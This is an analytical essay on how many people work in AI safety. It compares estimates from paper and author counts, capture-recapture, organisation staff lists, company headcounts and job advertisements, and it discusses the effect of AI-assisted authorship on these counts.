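A paper that matches "jailbreaking", "red teaming" and "gender bias" scores 2/3. A paper with a score of 1 is classed as pure safety, one with a score of 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. Roytburg and Miller score authors the same way across all their papers, so someone with one pure safety paper and one pure ethics paper counts as mixed.

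| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 | 6,442 |
| Authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 | 20,690 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 4,564 |

Requiring two papers removes 78% of the authors. It removes 87% of the pure safety authors but only 39% of the mixed ones, probably because someone with several papers has more chances to match a keyword from each list.

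The same data therefore give very different numbers of safety researchers, depending on who is counted. There are 13,426 people with at least one pure safety or mixed paper, and 1,233 with at least two papers and no ethics keywords in any of them. The stricter rule excludes people who wrote one safety paper and moved on, but also newcomers who haven't had time to write a second, which is a serious problem in a field growing this fast. The data also lack the 2025 papers from ICML and NeurIPS, which would have given many authors their second paper.

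The formula needs only the ratio of authors to papers. The 13,426 people wrote 3,483 pure safety or mixed papers, or 3.9 people per paper, compared with 4.6 under the assumptions above. At the lower ratio, the 999 papers from 2026 had about 3,850 authors, or about 1,160 FTE if they spent 30% of their time on safety. But this ratio covers six years, and more authors appear on a second paper over a longer period. The ratio for a single year should be higher, so 4.6 is still plausible.

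Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors of the same type. The figure was 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. These three percentages fit together exactly only if there are two types of author, so the calculation seems either to leave out the mixed authors, who make up half of the network, or to assign each of them to one side. The two fields may therefore be less separate than 83.1% suggests. Adding a separate count of ethics researchers to a count of safety researchers would also count the mixed authors twice.

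### Who is behind a name on a paper?

Most author counts are counts of names. Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, a study of growth in preprints, removes accents, punctuation and capital letters before comparing names. This correctly merges "José García" with "Jose Garcia" if they are one person. But it also counts two people called Wei Zhang as one author, and this happens more often in larger samples. The number of distinct names therefore grows more slowly than the number of people. To allow for this when comparing two sets of papers, Contaldi also draws random samples from the larger set to match the size of the smaller one.

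The opposite error occurs when one person publishes as both "J. Garcia" and "José García" and is counted as two authors. Identifiers such as ORCID, a number that researchers can register for, solve both problems for the authors who use them.

Even a correct list of authors shows little about who works on safety. A student who spends three months on a safety paper and then takes a job in finance counts the same as someone who has worked on safety all year. A cumulative count includes that student permanently. Some of the 16,126 people with a single paper in Roytburg and Miller's data must be former students like this, and others are newcomers who will write more.

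Honorary authorship also inflates the count by adding people who contributed little or nothing to the research. A research group might name the head of its department or the person who obtained the grant as an author.

Supervisors cause a different problem because they appear on many papers. Suppose one professor co-writes ten papers, each with three students who appear on none of the others. The papers have 40 author slots but only 31 authors, who wrote 1.29 papers each on average. An analyst who assumes that the typical author wrote one paper would get 40 people instead of 31. The formula works only with the mean number of papers per author, which a few prolific supervisors can raise a lot. Supervisors also probably spend only a small share of their time on each paper.

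### Counting academics whose work is relevant

Leech started with everyone in academic AI, rather than with safety papers, and estimated how much of their work helps with safety, whether or not they intend it to. In 2020, people often described AI safety as a field of about a hundred researchers, most of whom belonged to or had ties with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Leech argued that such figures left out a great deal of relevant academic work.

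The argument has three steps. First, some research that makes AI more capable also makes current systems safer, as when a vision system learns to cope with noise. Second, some of the work on making current systems safer will help control far more advanced ones. Third, academia is so large that even a small relevant share of it could match the dedicated field.

Leech put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000, and estimated the relevant share as

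relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, and S is the share that goes into short-term safety. CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety.

Suppose, with invented values, that C is 90%, S is 5%, CS is 10% and SL is 20%. The relevant share is then 2.8%, or about 2,500 people in a field of 90,000. Leech also assumed that this work is 80% less effective per unit than work aimed directly at advanced AI, which reduces the 2,500 to the equivalent of about 500. SL multiplies both parts of the formula, so lowering it from 20% to 5% cuts the result to about 125. If work on current systems didn't help with advanced ones, the result would be zero.

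Leech was highly confident that the academic contribution was notable but had low confidence in the numbers. The estimate was conservative because it left out industry, every subject except computer science, and the best-known academic safety centres, which Leech counted as part of the dedicated field. It also ignored the advantages of universities, such as experienced supervisors and influence on policy.

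The main objection, from a reader called Buck, was that alignment probably needs focused attention, so people who are trying to do something else will rarely solve its core problems. Buck guessed that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work when weighted by value. If relevant academics outnumber dedicated researchers by ten to one, that guess implies a discount of about 96%. With an 80% discount, the academics would contribute twice as much in total as the dedicated researchers.

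Another reader, Vojta, was unsure how much it matters whether researchers know why their topic is important. Not knowing might make their work 10% less useful, or 98% less. Others pointed out that mainstream research may speed up AI capabilities as much as safety, and that a lot of work on one problem, such as robustness, can't make up for neglecting another that also has to be solved.

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours accepted the central point but noted that it applies to most causes. Many academics study animals, for example, but it would be odd to conclude that animal welfare isn't neglected. Indirect work changes how AI safety compares with other causes only if safety gets more of it than they do. Leech replied that the absolute amount matters too, because people planning their work need to know whether thousands of others are about to join them.

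Leech later wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". That seems right to me if the argument is only that indirect work exists and may be substantial, but that argument leaves the size of the contribution almost completely unknown.

### More papers without more people

If each researcher writes more papers, the number of papers can grow while the number of people stays the same. AI writing tools may be having this effect. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted to three repositories between January 2018 and June 2024. They trained a program to recognise abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write, and dated each author's adoption of the tools from their first such abstract. They then compared adopters' output with that of similar authors who hadn't adopted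 them.

Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopting large language models was associated with posting 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (mainly social science and law). If every safety author's output rose by 36%, the assumed 1.3 papers per author would become about 1.8, and the estimate based on the 999 papers would fall from 4,600 people to about 3,400. But the study excluded the core AI fields to keep the boom in AI research from affecting the result, so its figures may not apply to safety researchers.

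On arXiv, the increase was larger for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions (43%) than for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries (24%). Someone who used the same number of papers per author for China and the United States could therefore overestimate how fast China's research workforce is growing compared with America's.

Researchers disagree about whether the tools caused the increase. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) explains the main criticism, which is that an author who is already writing more papers has more chances to set off the detector, so adoption will tend to coincide with rising output even if the tools have no effect. Simulations in which the tools had no effect produced similar increases. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) defends the link against this criticism. Kusumegi and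 colleagues themselves say they haven't shown causation. A different study, which covered the social and behavioural sciences, found increases of 15% in 2023 and 36% in 2024, but it also inferred adoption from the text.

Contaldi uses only the number of submissions to arXiv and the details attached to them, without any detectors. Outside computer science, submissions grew by about 8% a year until late 2025, then jumped. From December 2025 to September 2026, they were 17% above that trend. The jump followed the release of AI agents that can work on a research task for long periods with little supervision, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the agents caused it.

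The largest jump was in mathematics, where submissions rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. Contaldi splits this growth into the same three parts as the conversion formula and attributes about two thirds of it to an increase in distinct authors. That implies roughly 60% more authors, averaging about 15% more papers each, while the average number of authors per paper fell from 2.33 to 2.09. Applying the 2025 averages to the 2026 papers would have suggested that the number of authors had more than doubled.

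Even the 60% may not mean 60% more people were doing mathematics, because agents could also have helped people from other fields write a single paper.

Contaldi found no such jump in arXiv's categories for artificial intelligence and language processing, where many safety papers appear. Submissions there were below trend, but the trends were already steep, at 47% and 44% a year, so a similar effect could be hard to see. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month, which will make later counts harder to compare with earlier ones.

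### Papers without human authors

*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, by Abrishami, reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Part of the rise may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose AI use.

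Most of these papers still have human authors, but the names no longer show how much work people did. Contaldi's study, for example, has one author, but an AI model working under Contaldi's direction collected the data, carried out the analysis and wrote the first draft.

Other papers name no person. Quanta reports that OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on a computer science blog, discusses OpenAI's paper on the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. The paper's only listed author is "OpenAI". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the bloggers that the result was an achievement of the whole company, and that it would be wrong to single out the people who prompted the model and checked the proof. Most publishers don't allow AI tools as authors, because a tool can't take responsibility for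 a paper.

A company's name on a paper can stand for hundreds of people or for very little human work. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on mathematics and mathematical physics. According to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*, nearly all the results came from giving one instruction to one AI agent, though some took several attempts. A database that treats "OpenAI" as an author will record one researcher, while a database that accepts only human names will record none. An analyst who assumes 2.09 authors per paper, the average for mathematics, and 1.2 papers per author will estimate about 1,260 people.

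An author's name can also stand for an AI model. *What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, describes a physics preprint from February 2026 by four physicists and Kevin Weil of OpenAI, who was an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT. A count of authors' names would record five people.

These examples come from mathematics and physics, and nobody seems to have counted the safety papers signed by companies or models. Such papers would be easy to exclude from a headcount if databases marked them consistently. It would be much harder to correct for papers with ordinary bylines where an AI agent did most of the work.

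### Estimating how many people are missing from two lists

A list of authors is always incomplete, but comparing two incomplete lists can sometimes show how many people are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of all the fish.

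For people, the first catch might be a list of conference authors and the second a list of people who post on a safety forum:

total = people on list A × people on list B ÷ people on both

Suppose lists A and B each have 400 names, and 80 people are on both. A fifth of the people on list B are also on list A, so list A probably covers a fifth of the field, and the total is 400 × 400 ÷ 80 = 2,000. Together the lists contain 720 different people, which leaves 1,280 on neither.

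This works only if being on one list makes a person no more or less likely to be on the other. The next table shows how the estimate changes when that isn't true. In each case the field has 2,000 people and each list has 400 names.

| Who is on the lists (invented) | People on both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 20% chance of being on each list | 80 | 2,000 |
| 500 very active people have a 50% chance of being on each list, and the other 1,500 have a 10% chance | 140 | 1,143 |
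| 1,000 academics have a 35% chance of being on list A and 5% on list B, and 1,000 forum users have the reverse | 35 | 4,571 |

In AI safety, both problems are likely. Well-known researchers publish at conferences, post on forums and attend the same events, so they appear on many lists, which makes the estimate too low. But many academics who work on robustness never use a safety forum, and many forum users never submit to a conference, which makes the estimate too high. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. With three or more lists, statisticians can allow for some of the links between lists, but they must still make assumptions about the people on none of them.

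The lists that Leech collected in 2020 show the difficulty. Besides the 94 people on the Alignment Forum, they include about 110 researchers in a review of work published in 2019, 400 members of an 80,000 Hours email group, almost all of them junior, and 778 names in a database called AI Watch. Leech warned that AI Watch contained many inactive people and people who worked on other risks, and its last big update was in 2018. The lists overlap, but Leech doesn't say by how much. The estimated total would be about 210 if 50 people were on both the forum list and the review list, but about 340 if only 30 were.

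Errors in matching names also affect the result. If the analyst fails to match "J. Garcia" on one list with "José García" on the other, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. Both lists have to use the same definition of safety and cover the same period, since people who joined the field after the first list was made couldn't have been on it. The method can't account for people with no chance of appearing on either list, such as company staff who neither publish nor post.

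## How many people are found by counting organisations and jobs?

Another way to estimate the number of people in AI safety is to list the organisations that work on it and add up their staff. This includes people whom estimates based on authorship miss because they rarely write papers, such as campaigners and civil servants. The best-known count of this kind is Stephen McAleese's LessWrong post *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTE) work on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, for a total of 1,100. McAleese's 2022 count was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTE.

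### How McAleese counted

For the 2022 count, McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. This definition excluded research on self-driving cars and on bias. The count covered engineers and analysts as well as scientists.

McAleese listed the organisations and gave each low, middle and high estimates. The best evidence was a web page naming an organisation's researchers. Where no such page existed, McAleese asked people who worked there, looked at who had written its papers and posts, or used LinkedIn's staff numbers.

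People outside these organisations were harder to count. McAleese at first used the number of people posting on the Alignment Forum, but a reader pointed out that many leading posters were already counted as employees of a listed organisation. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted in the previous six months and added about 80 who hadn't already been counted, including independent researchers and academics.

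Readers also disputed the non-technical figures. One argued for about 55 people instead of 93, partly because two of the listed organisations had no full-time researchers. McAleese deleted those two and lowered the figures for several others, but also added organisations that readers said were missing, and the total stayed at around 100.

For the 2025 count, McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to search for organisations, and also used data from Ryan Kidd of MATS. McAleese then checked each organisation's website, team page, LinkedIn profile and output. The number for each organisation was "an intuitive guess" based on this information. The table shows some of the entries.

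| Organisation | Technical FTE | Non-technical FTE |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 25 |
| European AI Office | | 50 |
| Anthropic | 40 | |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | | 25 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 10 | |
| Yaodong Yang's group, Peking University | 10 | |

The technical list has 69 entries (70 in the text of the post) with 629 FTE. Three organisations had closed, which leaves 604 FTE. The total in the first version of the post was 620 because it listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTE in one row and 40 in the other. A reader noticed, and McAleese replaced the two rows with a single row of 30. The non-technical table adds up to 489 FTE at 45 organisations, although the figures in the revised text are 500 FTE at 49.

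A third of the technical entries are exactly 5 or 10, so they probably include many rough guesses. This matters less for the total than for any single organisation's figure, as long as the guesses are too high about as often as too low.

### How fast has the field grown?

McAleese also used the list to estimate the size of the field in earlier years. The model assumes that every organisation has had its present number of staff since it was founded:

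FTE in year y = the sum of current FTE at all organisations founded by year y and still open

Google DeepMind therefore counts as 30 technical FTE in every year since 2010. An exponential curve fitted to the yearly totals gives growth of 21% a year in technical FTE and 24% a year in technical organisations. For non-technical work, McAleese found that a straight line fits well and estimated growth at about 30% a year. But a straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth falls over time, and the 30% can only be some kind of average.

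The model overestimates how many people worked in the field in its early years. One reader remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI in 2015, while the model gives about 50 for technical work alone. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. Overestimating the early totals makes growth look too slow. If every organisation doubled its staff but nobody founded a new one, the model would show no growth. The 2022 version assumed that each organisation had grown steadily since its founding, and estimated growth of 28% a year.

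The 2022 curve predicted 484 technical FTE for 2025, 20% below the new count of 604. That is quite good for a three-year forecast, but the test is weak because the new list is more inclusive than the old one. The next table applies the 2025 list to 2022 by adding up the current staff of every listed organisation that already existed then.

| | 2022 count | 2025 list applied to 2022 | 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|
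| Technical FTE | 300 | 386 | 604 |
| Non-technical FTE | 100 | 294 | 489 |

Non-technical work appears to have grown almost fivefold in three years if we compare the two published counts, but by only about two thirds if we use the same list for both years. The 2022 figure in the middle column is too high because many of these organisations were smaller then, so the true growth is probably between the two. Much of the apparent increase must come from adding older organisations and raising the estimates for others. For example, the first version of the 2022 count had a middle estimate of 10 people for the Leverhulme Centre, a research institute founded in 2016. McAleese cut this to 4 after readers objected, and the 2025 list has 25.

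Another reader noticed that the estimates for past years keep going up. The estimate of technical researchers in 2016 was fewer than 50 in the 2022 post, but more than 100 in the 2025 post. One explanation is that each new count includes people who had been in the field for years but whom earlier counts missed. If so, the latest count is also missing people, and the reader estimated that the true number was 50–100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTE in 2025. McAleese replied that some of the increase came from the new assumption about how organisations grow, so the reader's correction is probably too large. But other readers have also pointed to people the count leaves out.

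### Who is missing from the list?

The most detailed criticism came from a member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a university research group in Berkeley. The critic called CHAI's entry a "major undercount" because about 18 people there did technical safety work and the list had 10. The list also left out many Chinese groups, including some that openly describe their work as AI safety.

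The same critic argued that McAleese had really counted people at AI safety organisations. This misses many people who work on safety at organisations that don't describe themselves that way, especially in universities. It also includes some people at safety organisations who don't work on safety, but the critic expected the undercounting to be larger.

McAleese agreed that the count was only a proxy for the size of the field. For example, it leaves out a researcher who splits the week between testing language models on ordinary benchmarks and developing alignment methods. McAleese considered adding a category for such people and asked for the names of missing organisations. The published table still has 10 for CHAI.

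University groups account for about 130 of the 604 technical FTE, and most of these groups belong to individual professors whose work is well known among people concerned about catastrophic risk. Far more people than that write safety papers. Most of the 2026 safety papers at ICLR and ICML have no known link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, so their authors probably work at places that McAleese's method would miss.

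The only clearly Chinese group in the technical list is at Peking University, with under 2% of the total. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's data, 12% of safety articles have a Chinese affiliation. The Observatory defines safety much more broadly, but the gap is so large that the critic is probably right about missing groups.

The non-technical count may instead be too high. A member of the Leverhulme Centre said that its 25 FTE covered varied work in ethics, governance and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of it was relevant to the governance of very advanced AI. That would be about six people. They expected similar overcounting at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which has 15 FTE. McAleese accepted that some of these estimates might be too high.

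If safety is defined narrowly, the technical figure is probably too low and the non-technical figure may be too high. The total of 1,100 could still be roughly right if these errors cancelled out, but the nearly even split between technical and non-technical work would be wrong.

### Which estimates are copies of one another?

80,000 Hours has published several estimates. In 2022 it estimated that about 300 people were working directly on reducing existential risk from AI, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500. To get this figure, it estimated what share of the people listed for each organisation in the AI Watch database worked directly on the problem.

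*AI Watch* wasn't designed to measure the size of the field, and Rice describes a listing in it as "mostly a sociological indication" that someone is associated with the safety community and claims to work on safety. A reader of McAleese's 2022 post also found that the data omitted several well-known researchers and organisations such as the Alignment Research Center and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

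In December 2022, 80,000 Hours raised its estimate to about 400 full-time equivalents (FTE), with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. It said the change reflected a better method, not growth in the field. The new figure combined three estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Technical FTE | Governance and strategy FTE |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 | 151 |
| Gavin Leech's 2020 method, adapted | 580 | 100 |
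| McAleese's 2022 list, adapted | 267 | 81 |
| Geometric mean (calculated) | 312 | 107 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, and it gives less weight to one unusually high number than an ordinary average does. The two means add up to 419, which rounds to 400. The estimate based on Leech is the highest for technical work because it includes academics whose research is relevant to the problem.

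McAleese's count from 2022 also came to 400, but the two figures aren't independent, because McAleese's list was one of the three inputs to the 80,000 Hours figure. The other two inputs came from elsewhere, so the match isn't entirely circular, but it is only weak evidence that either figure is right.

In 2023, people often said that there were about 300 alignment researchers in the world. The figure probably came from either McAleese's 2022 technical count or the first estimate from 80,000 Hours, which both gave the same number. Only the 80,000 Hours estimate includes governance.

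| Estimate | Date | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2022 | 80,000 Hours, from AI Watch |
| 400 | 2022 | McAleese's first list |
| 400 | December 2022 | 80,000 Hours, partly from McAleese and AI Watch |
| 1,100 | 2025 | McAleese's second list |
| 1,100 | Later | Guide by 80,000 Hours, copied from McAleese |
| "A few thousand" | 2026 | 80,000 Hours, no published method |

The last estimate appears in both the guide on power-seeking AI and a February 2026 article from 80,000 Hours, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*. In the article, Qureshi (2026) writes that only a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI. 80,000 Hours includes problems other than misalignment in this figure, such as the use of AI to seize power, which is partly why the estimate is higher than 1,100.

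There seems to be no new count of the whole field for 2026, and the old ones may already be well out of date. One estimate from this spring is that fellowships in technical safety research will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. If each fellow worked full time for three months, they would add 500 to 625 FTE, about as many as McAleese's entire technical list. The three months are an assumption, and some fellowships are part-time. But anyone counting the field for 2026 would have to decide whether to include trainees, which could double the technical total.

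### Safety staff at the largest AI companies

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column, gives a count of safety staff at the leading AI companies. The companies declined to tell Olson how many people they employed on safety, so the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages. The column also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, so the two articles contain the same count.

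Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

McAleese's list has 85 technical FTE at three of these companies and no entry for xAI. For Anthropic it has 40, a third of the Glass.ai figure. Most of the gap probably comes from the different definitions, though the companies also grew between the two counts. McAleese looked at the companies' research agendas and publications and tried to include only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. Glass.ai also included people who secure AI products or try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. It counted fellows on temporary contracts too, and people who take part in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws.

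If the 373 replaced McAleese's figures for these companies, including the 20 non-technical FTE at OpenAI and DeepMind, the total for the field would rise from about 1,100 to about 1,370. So even a fairly large error in the company figures would not bring the total to several thousand. Reaching that would require counting many more people at universities and other companies.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said that the Glass.ai estimates were too low, but none gave its own number. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many people there reduce risks from advanced AI for a living. This is hard to assess from outside. An engineer who builds the training system for a new model may spend a day a week on tests for dangerous behaviour, but a headcount has to either include or exclude that person. A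 company that wants to look responsible also has a reason to prefer a generous definition. Olson argues that the companies' refusal to publish figures is a sign that safety may not be the priority they claim it is. That may be so, but AI companies also keep secret a lot of other information about their staff and models.

McAleese acknowledged the same difficulty when a reader asked why the entries for Anthropic and DeepMind were so small. Many people who work on safety some of the time could together add a lot to a company's total. Another reader thought that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with 30 on the list.

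### Why job titles mislead

Job titles are often too vague to show whether someone works on safety. "Member of technical staff" is a common title at AI companies, and someone who holds it might look for deception in models or make them run faster. Glass.ai tried to include safety workers with such titles, so it had to rely on whatever else they had made public. This makes it easy to miss people who write little about their work.

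A more specific title can also be misleading. A "trust and safety" manager may deal with spam and abusive users. A "responsible AI" lead at a bank may check whether credit models comply with the law, which is safety work under the broad definition but not under the narrow one. Someone who designs crash tests for self-driving cars could call themselves an AI safety engineer, although McAleese's 2022 definition excluded that work. A search for titles containing "safety" would find the manager and the engineer but miss the lead at the bank, as well as an interpretability researcher whose title was "research scientist".

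Profiles also go out of date when people change jobs without updating them. Someone with two part-time posts may appear twice. Profiles rarely show how much time a person spends on each task, so profile searches are better for estimating headcounts than full-time equivalents (FTE).

### Counts from job advertisements and research output

Job advertisements are public and describe the work in more detail than a job title does. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analysed the open positions at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Research made up only 12% of open positions at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work made up 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier.

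Denain and Hutcheson don't report a share for safety, and such a share would show which staff the companies were looking for, not which staff they had. They point out that a team with 20 open positions might be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. If a company has 100 safety staff who rarely leave and is opening sales offices all over the world, safety's share of its advertisements could be close to zero while the team stays the same size.

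The third method identifies AI workers by what they produce. For example, Stanford HAI used data from Zeki, a commercial firm, to count 220,520 authors and inventors in the United States, followed by 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The 21 countries in the published chart add up to about 523,000, but this isn't a world total because China isn't included.

Coverage may also be uneven among the included countries. The data contain only 5,960 authors and inventors in South Korea, fewer than in Switzerland. But South Korea had 14.3 granted AI patents per 100,000 people in 2024, or about 7,400 patents. Some inventors have many patents, but it would still be surprising if a country with so many AI patents had so few people producing AI research and inventions. The chart is labelled as counting "top" authors and inventors, so Zeki may leave out many whose work is less prominent.

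Stanford HAI also reports what these people specialise in, discussing fields such as healthcare, computer vision, software engineering and hardware. The closest to safety is security, privacy and cryptography, which accounts for 15% of the authors and inventors in Saudi Arabia. Most of that work probably concerns protecting data and networks, so it can't be used to count people working on AI safety.

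### How many AI workers are there for each safety worker?

People often compare the number of safety workers with the number of people working on AI in general. In 2022, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that about 100 researchers worked on AI safety and more than 100,000 on making AI more capable, or one safety researcher for every thousand capabilities researchers. With 300 safety researchers, the ratio would be one for every 330. McAleese thought 100,000 was far too high, because the count of capabilities researchers should include only people who advance the state of the art. If there were 10,000 of those, the ratio would be one for every 33.

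More recent figures also give very different ratios.

| Safety workers | All AI workers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| 604 technical FTE (McAleese) | 523,000 authors and inventors in 21 countries | 0.12% |
| 1,100 FTE (McAleese) | 523,000 authors and inventors in 21 countries | 0.21% |
| 3,000 people, as one reading of "a few thousand" | 523,000 authors and inventors in 21 countries | 0.57% |
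| 373 people at four companies (Glass.ai) | 11,000 employees at those companies | 3.4% |

Each of the first three rows compares figures that were counted in different ways. Zeki counts anyone with enough visible AI output, including people who apply machine learning to medicine or write software for it. A university researcher who makes image classifiers more robust is in the total for all AI workers but probably not in McAleese's count of safety workers. The first two rows also divide full-time equivalents by a headcount, and the safety figures include some people in China while the total doesn't.

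The last row uses a broad definition on both sides, because the 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and office staff. The next table uses a stricter definition on only one side. It assumes that a fifth of the employees, or 2,200, do research. I invented that figure because the companies don't publish the real one.

| | All 11,000 employees | 2,200 research staff (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
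| 373 safety staff (Glass.ai) | 3.4% | 17% |
| 85 technical safety FTE (McAleese) | 0.8% | 3.9% |

Dividing the smaller safety figure by all employees gives 0.8%, which could make the companies look careless. Dividing the larger one by research staff gives 17%, which could make them look responsible. It is more consistent to compare the smaller figure with research staff, which gives 3.4%, and the larger figure with all employees, which gives 3.9%. These two results are close only because of the assumed number of researchers. If half of all employees did research, the 3.4% would fall to 1.5%.

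Comparisons with other fields have the same problem. One reader of McAleese's 2025 post compared the 1,100 with the United Kingdom's estimated 690,900 full-time-equivalent green jobs in 2023. Another replied that most green jobs, as the government defines them, aren't research jobs. A fairer comparison would either count only people who research climate change, or add to the safety side everyone who installs, tests and monitors safeguards in AI products.

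It is also uncertain how the ratio is changing. A reader compared the 21% yearly growth in technical safety staff with growth of perhaps 30–40% in research on AI capabilities. At 21% and 35%, the number of safety workers per capabilities worker would fall by about 10% a year. But the 21% is probably too low, because McAleese's model uses each organisation's present staff count for every year since it was founded. The reader's 30–40% was based partly on the growth of the leading companies, where many new employees sell products or help customers use them.
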